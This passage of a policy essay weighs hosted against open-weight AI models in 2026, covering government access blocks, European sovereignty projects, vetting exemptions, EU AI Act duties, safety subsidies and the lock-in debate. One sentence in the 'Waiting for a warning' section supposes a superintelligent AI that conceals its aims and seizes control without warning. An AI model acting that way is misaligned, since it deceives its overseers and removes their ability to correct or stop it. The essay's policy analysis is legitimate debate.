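AI companies have also withheld models from whole countries. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu immediately offered the affected developers free tokens and help with switching. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported countries.

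These bans probably gave Chinese providers some customers, but they aren't the reason China has its own models. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT there, and Chinese rules require providers to register public AI services and censor their answers. Baidu and Alibaba had launched their chatbots more than a year before OpenAI blocked the API. According to the providers' misuse reports, the people who most wanted Claude or ChatGPT often kept using them through resellers or by disguising their locations.

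Commercial disputes can have similar effects on a smaller scale. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, Anthropic cut off most of the company's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf looked for other companies that hosted Claude and gave its customers a discount on Google's Gemini. It was moving towards another closed provider, so providers could still control how the models were used.

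### When the government decides who gets a model

In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and restored it after weeks of negotiation. The same month OpenAI limited new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. The developers had previously made those decisions themselves.

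The report relies on anonymous sources. One said a new government clearinghouse for security flaws, called Gold Eagle, would approve which companies got access. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said companies make the decisions. Even if that is legally true, customers had just seen the government block two models that were already on sale.

As with Huawei's phones, the government made the decision, not the supplier. After Kimi K3's release in July, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if America slows itself down.

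There is little direct evidence that customers left because of the block. Open-weight models gained share quickly on Vercel's gateway that summer, but the rise had begun before the block, and much of the later growth was in cheap consumer services that did not need Mythos. K3 was released two and a half weeks after access returned, which makes any effect of the block even harder to isolate.

Most firms would probably respond to such a risk by arranging a backup. Suppose a firm would lose $200,000 if its hosted model disappeared for three weeks, and thinks there is a 5% chance of that each year. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If it can keep an open-weight model tested and ready for $5,000 a year, it should, even if it still sends all its work to the hosted model. Market shares wouldn't change, but the firm's switching cost would fall almost to zero. The next price rise or refused request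 could then be enough to make it leave.

### Europe's preparations

European governments have reacted more to the possibility that the United States could restrict their AI supply than to any restrictions it has imposed. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups for chip exports. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, and the others faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The European Commission and Poland objected. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May that it would withdraw it, but the rule had shown that even close allies could face a quota.

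In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. That autumn the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. This is one of the few well-documented cases of a customer in Europe leaving a hosted American service after a reported cutoff.

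European support for local AI began before the events of 2026, so the June block can't explain all of it. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven centres at a cost of about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. In September 2025 the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights. France's armed forces ministry then agreed to use Mistral's models on computers under French control. Like Galileo, these projects are meant both to insure against a cutoff and to build a European industry.

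They also leave much of the dependence in place. Mistral's own data centre was designed around 18,000 Nvidia processors, and Europe has no comparable chip of its own. European control over hosting would protect a ministry if an American company closed its account. It would give much less protection against an American ban on chip exports, although chips already in Europe would keep working.

American suppliers have tried to reassure these customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it lost the case. An AI provider that did the same with a model's weights would give up its power to withdraw the model.

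### The supplier's influence as a security risk

The US government has treated an American supplier's influence over its own models as a danger. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

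The government may have labeled Anthropic a risk at least partly to punish it for a public disagreement. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said.

The appeals ruling still complicates the control strategy, which depends on someone other than the user having a say in how a model is used. Anthropic had told a court in April that it could neither see what its models were doing inside the Pentagon's systems nor shut them down. If the Pentagon still thought the company had too much influence, promising not to monitor or disconnect government customers may not be enough to reassure them. They would also have to trust how the company trains and updates the model.

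A defence ministry outside the United States has more reason to worry than the Pentagon, which can at least rely on American courts and laws. The ministry can't easily know whether a foreign provider has altered a model, or whether that provider's government has asked it to. Running a fixed copy of an open-weight model would remove the risk of later changes, but not the risk of hidden flaws from its training.

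Most businesses have no plans for autonomous weapons and will never have this dispute. But governments are large customers, and a closed provider that insists on a right to refuse some uses could lose their business to a competitor that doesn't, even if both keep their weights secret.

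## What policy now makes cheap, and the dispute over lock-in

Governments influence the AI market through their rules and purchases. No major government appears to subsidise hosted models on the grounds that they can be monitored, and several American measures and proposals from 2026 favour open-weight models instead.

### Testing closed models and exempting open ones

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for the government to test the most advanced AI models before their release. On 4 August, White House staff showed companies the resulting framework, which they don't plan to publish. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. A developer that takes part gives the government 30 days to examine a model before release. During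 that time, few employees can use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

The review is voluntary, but if closed models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that lead. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so developers may struggle to fit the review around their own testing.

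Open-weight models are exempt from the White House's AI vetting plan. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models in general, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says it is for those made by US companies. The difference hardly matters, because Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for vetting. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

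The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they matched the most advanced models. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models were covered.

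One argument for the exemption is that open-weight models have been less capable, so testing them would slow American developers for little benefit. But if two models are equally capable, testing before release is more valuable for the open one, because the government can't recall published weights. It can still act against a closed model after release, as it did when it blocked two of Anthropic's models in June.

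### Federal help for American open weights

In November, two senior House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they also wanted government agencies to use these developers' products, which they thought would make private companies more confident in the products. The proposal combines a subsidy with an attempt to start a network effect, but it would promote the kind of model that the control strategy is meant to compete with.

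Garbarino and Moolenaar warned that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on its technology. The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. If American open-weight models replaced Chinese ones, buyers might worry less about hidden flaws or censorship. But the switch wouldn't give anyone more power to monitor or refuse use, because the same hosts could run the American models and anyone could still download them. The government could ask for safety tests in return for the computing power, though The Jerusalem Post mentions no such condition.

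Support for open weights is not yet settled policy. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found that the White House's August strategy for national security technology lists 12 subfields of AI but does not mention open weights, though its lists are explicitly incomplete. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

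### Disclosure and threatened sanctions

The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese AI models to say so on their websites. The aim would be to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, reports that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

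The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb said it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them all through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters runs a heavily retrained version of Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure.

Disclosure would embarrass both companies equally, even though an outside host could monitor Airbnb's use and no model provider could monitor Thomson Reuters' use. A company could avoid the embarrassment by switching to an American open-weight model and hosting it itself. It would then have nothing to disclose, and the government would be even less likely to detect misuse.

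The threat of sanctions was more serious. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by copying an Anthropic model and using restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that such copying could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that cut Huawei off from Google.

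By 20 November officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne. The administration had also held off in June, before K3 existed, when a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. It wanted to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

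Sanctions might not have stopped Americans from using K3. Stout explains that the Entity List restricts exports to a company, so it wouldn't prevent anyone from downloading that company's published model. A ban under emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government has a stronger legal position when it restricts services and transactions, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

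A ban that followed this legal path could reduce control. The government might stop American hosts from selling access to K3 but fail to stop downloads. Customers with enough hardware could then run K3 themselves, without a host that could monitor them. Other customers would have to choose a different model, so the ban would be most effective against those who were already easy to monitor.

### Europe's lighter duties for open models

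The European Union's AI Act reduces the paperwork for developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence. The reduction doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the law's term for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025:

| Duty | Closed model | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
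|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

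The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, Meta's Llama licence wouldn't qualify, because it makes very large companies ask for permission.

The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × parameters used for each token × tokens in the training data.

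Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 still did better than the Llama model on most standard tests. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but an efficient developer may avoid the heavier duties until it does.

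For ordinary models, the saving is tiny compared with the cost of training, so it probably has little effect on what users pay. The limit matters more, because a developer of an open model can do little about misuse after release, which makes the duty to reduce serious risks harder to meet than it is for a closed model. European law therefore gives closed models a slight advantage at the top of the market, while the American framework delays only closed models.

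### Paying for safety directly

A government could also pay for safety itself. AI Frontiers has proposed rewards including tax credits and government purchasing, and Jensen has suggested attaching safety conditions to cheap computing.

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its safety spending from its tax bill. Suppose a developer already spends $100 million a year on safety, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $110 million. If the credit covers all of that spending, the government pays $22 million to get an extra $10 million of safety work. If it covers only spending above last year's level, the government pays $2 million for the same increase. Under the cheaper design, however, each increase raises the level the developer has to beat the next year.

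Tax officials would also have to decide which work counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could claim the credit for work it would have done anyway. Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a tax break for research in China and estimated in 2021 that about a quarter of the research spending firms reported was other costs relabelled as research.

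Government purchasing avoids some of this because an agency can refuse to buy until a provider meets its conditions. American agencies already require most cloud services to pass a security review called FedRAMP. An AI version could require providers to look for misuse, report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models. The incentive depends on how much the government buys. If the conditions cost a provider $20 million a year and it keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it needs $200 million a year in extra government sales to break even. The Clipper chip failed partly because government orders were too small to influence the wider market.

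American purchasing policy also discourages lock-in. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to guard against dependence on one AI supplier, for example by making sure they could move their data. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for the first year, a low introductory price that came from the companies rather than government policy.

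Providing cheap computing gives the government more control over how a developer uses public money, because the operator of a public computing centre can limit which jobs run there. The government could also provide the computing in instalments and withhold the last one until a model passed its tests. With an open-weight model, the tests have to come before publication, because the developer needs nothing more from the government afterwards.

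Even if the government ensures that free computing is used for safety research, the developer receiving it can move its own chips from safety to performance. The subsidy may therefore add less safety work than it seems to. To tell whether the developer is doing more safety work in total, the government would have to look at the developer's whole budget.

### Why some people want lock-in

For people worried about catastrophic misuse, the best reason to keep users on hosted models is that when a model is released, nobody knows everything it can do. A developer that hosts a model first can still publish the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Keeping that choice open matters most when the danger is both large and uncertain.

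This argument depends on lock-in as well as hosting. If users can switch to an equally good open-weight model after their first refused request, the provider's ability to refuse prevents very little. Supporters of the strategy therefore accept that safety may require weaker competition.

How much protection comes from keeping a model's weights private depends on how quickly open models catch up. Suppose publishing the weights would let criminals do $4 billion of extra damage a year, and an equally capable open model will appear in six months regardless. Keeping the weights private would prevent about $2 billion of damage, plus whatever damage people avoid by using the time to repair weak systems. If the open model will appear in one month, the $2 billion falls to about $330 million.

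Anthropic has said it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic would then have to oppose the best open-weight models or decide their dangers were acceptable.

### Whether open weights discourage investment

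Dean Ball, quoted in the previous section on China's reasons for publishing weights, makes an economic case against open-weight models. Stout quotes him as calling them "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress, because they discourage companies from investing in the most advanced models.

A shorter lead over free models could plausibly deter a developer from training a new one. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion to train a model and then earns $600 million a month, after running costs, until a free model catches up. With a six-month lead it earns $3.6 billion, a profit of $600 million, but with a four-month lead it earns $2.4 billion and loses $600 million. A developer that expected the shorter lead wouldn't train the model, even if users would have valued it at far more than $3 billion.

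Ball predicts that a world of open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. If companies can't recover the cost of training, only governments may be willing to pay for it. Ball's employer, OpenAI, profits from closed models, though it signed the open letter supporting open weights.

Stout answers that the market is working as it should when a free product becomes good enough for most customers. Free alternatives are little threat to the best model if customers still pay for it, and if they don't, they have decided it isn't worth the extra money. On this view, Ball can't claim both that the leading models remain much more valuable and that open weights will destroy investment in them. Stout also points out that private developers supply open-source software without state funding, and that companies make money from the data, applications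 and services around it.

Stout's first point is hasty, because investment can fall without disappearing. In the example above, customers value the better model highly in both cases, and a difference of two months determines whether anyone trains it. The comparison with open-source software is also limited, as it was for Linux, because volunteers can't pay for a training run. Still, closed models kept most of the spending on Vercel's gateway even after losing most of the tokens. So far, customers have kept paying for the best models, as Stout's argument requires.

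The two also disagree about trade. Ball attributes China's open-weight releases partly to a familiar strategy of aggressive exports. Stout replies that a company selling below cost to ruin its competitors must be able to raise prices later, and it is hard to see how a laboratory could do that after giving its model away. However, the Chinese government might accept foreign influence in place of profit. American companies that build products on Chinese models may come to depend on the next version, even though nobody can take away the one they have.

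Stout wants API providers to police misuse in general as well as copying, and calls them the "least-cost avoiders", a legal term for whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. This argument doesn't cover self-hosting, where there is no provider. Stout accepts that gap partly because open models also help defenders. A small local model might protect billions of devices from fraudulent messages for almost nothing, which a $200-a-month subscription can't do.

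### The danger of concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, thinks the main danger lies with the people who control the models. He wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to a proposal to license the developers of advanced AI. He argues that because a model is a general-purpose tool, no developer can guarantee that people will never misuse it. The only way to come close, in his view, is to keep the full model private and give everyone else a restricted service.

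Howard argues that this creates a new danger as AI gets more powerful. People with the full model can study it, alter it and use it to build better ones, so they widen their lead over people who have only the service. If the service also provides most people's information, its owner can influence what they believe. Such power attracts those who want it for its own sake, and they may get it by stealing the weights, training their own model, or rising through the company or the government agency that supervises it.

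Other researchers share this worry but do not recommend open weights. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI might seize control of a country, because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They propose sharing access among several independent institutions, which would be possible with hosted models.

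Making hosted models cheap is milder than the licensing that Howard opposed, since people could still publish and run open weights. But if the strategy succeeded, most people would still use the restricted service. A few companies would see users' requests and decide which to refuse, and the American government's actions in June 2026 showed that a state can take over some of those decisions.

Open weights would reduce this concentration less than Howard hoped. In 2023 Howard thought that an organisation could train a leading model for about $100 million, and that gamers might pool their computers to train one. Just running Kimi K3 now takes about 24 expensive processors. Alexander notes that people can use an open-weight model but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory could. Open weights protect users from being monitored or cut off, but whoever owns the most computers still has the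 power to build the next model.

### Waiting for a warning

Alexander is neutral about open weights and thinks the six-month gap makes an early ban less urgent. If the leading closed models are safe, their developers can use them to learn what the next open-weight models will be able to do and prepare for it. Defenders would still have the better models when dangerous open-weight models arrived.

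That time helps more against some threats than others. Six months is enough to fix most software, although many organisations install fixes late. By contrast, the first COVID-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and they took much longer to reach most of the world.

Alexander also expects a smaller disaster before a very large one. He thinks criminals will use open-weight models for hacking and do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments will then restrict the models. AI should make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Most attacks by terrorist groups have killed nobody, so the first AI-assisted one would probably kill few people and cause an immediate political reaction.

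Alexander admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so a large attack may become possible before anyone attempts a small one. A ban also can't remove the model used in the first attack, so the argument works only if that model is much less dangerous than the ones the ban would stop. Alexander makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that tried to take control, because it would give no warning until it was ready.

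On this view, cheap hosted models are most useful to the control strategy as a temporary measure. They would have to hold back misuse only until defences improved or a warning led governments to do more, so they wouldn't need to keep users for decades.

### Staged and selective openness

Several proposals would have developers publish only some weights, or publish them later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February and larger ones in May, August and November, and looked for misuse between releases. A developer can also host its newest model and publish the weights of older ones. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which it had been using in 2024.

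Such a delay addresses part of Ball's objection, because the developer keeps the model to itself while the model is most profitable. It also gives defenders the preparation time that Alexander describes. But if a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, the delay loses the developer customers without protecting anyone.

Openness can also depend on what a model can do. A developer could publish a model's weights only if tests showed that the model added little to the harm possible with existing open-weight models. The reported American plan to test open-weight models once they reach the frontier is similar. This approach would need agreed tests for dangerous abilities, and the testers would have to try retraining the model, since a criminal could do so after release.

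Developers might instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. Filtering didn't harm the model's other abilities, and the model still lacked this knowledge after they trained it on 300 million tokens of such text. But it could still reason with dangerous information that someone included in a request. Filtering is also less promising against hacking, because the same knowledge of software helps attackers and ordinary programmers.

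### Facts and values

Researchers could investigate some of these disagreements. They could measure how much misuse hosted providers stop, and compare open and closed models on dangerous abilities rather than general ones. If open models trail closed ones by six months in programming but two years in designing pathogens, both Alexander and supporters of lock-in would have reason to worry less about open weights for now. Researchers could also get evidence on Ball's claim by tracking how much developers invest after an open model matches their own. Whether a small disaster will come before a large one is also a factual question, but it would be unsafe to wait and find out.

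Better evidence wouldn't settle the whole dispute. Suppose everyone agreed that moving most people to hosted models would prevent one attack every ten years, each of which would have killed a thousand people. Someone with Howard's views might still oppose the move, because a few companies and governments could then read and block most people's use of AI. A supporter of lock-in might accept that loss of freedom to save the thousand lives. They would also disagree about who has to prove their case first, the developer who wants to publish a model or the government that wants to discourage it.

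People also disagree about how fast AI should advance. Ball uses "decelerationist" as a criticism, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe would see slower investment as a reason to support open weights.

National loyalty also influences the argument. American lawmakers object to dependence on Chinese models that American companies can download and keep. A German or Malaysian company that relied on a hosted American model would be more dependent on a foreign power than those American companies are, because it would have no copy to fall back on.
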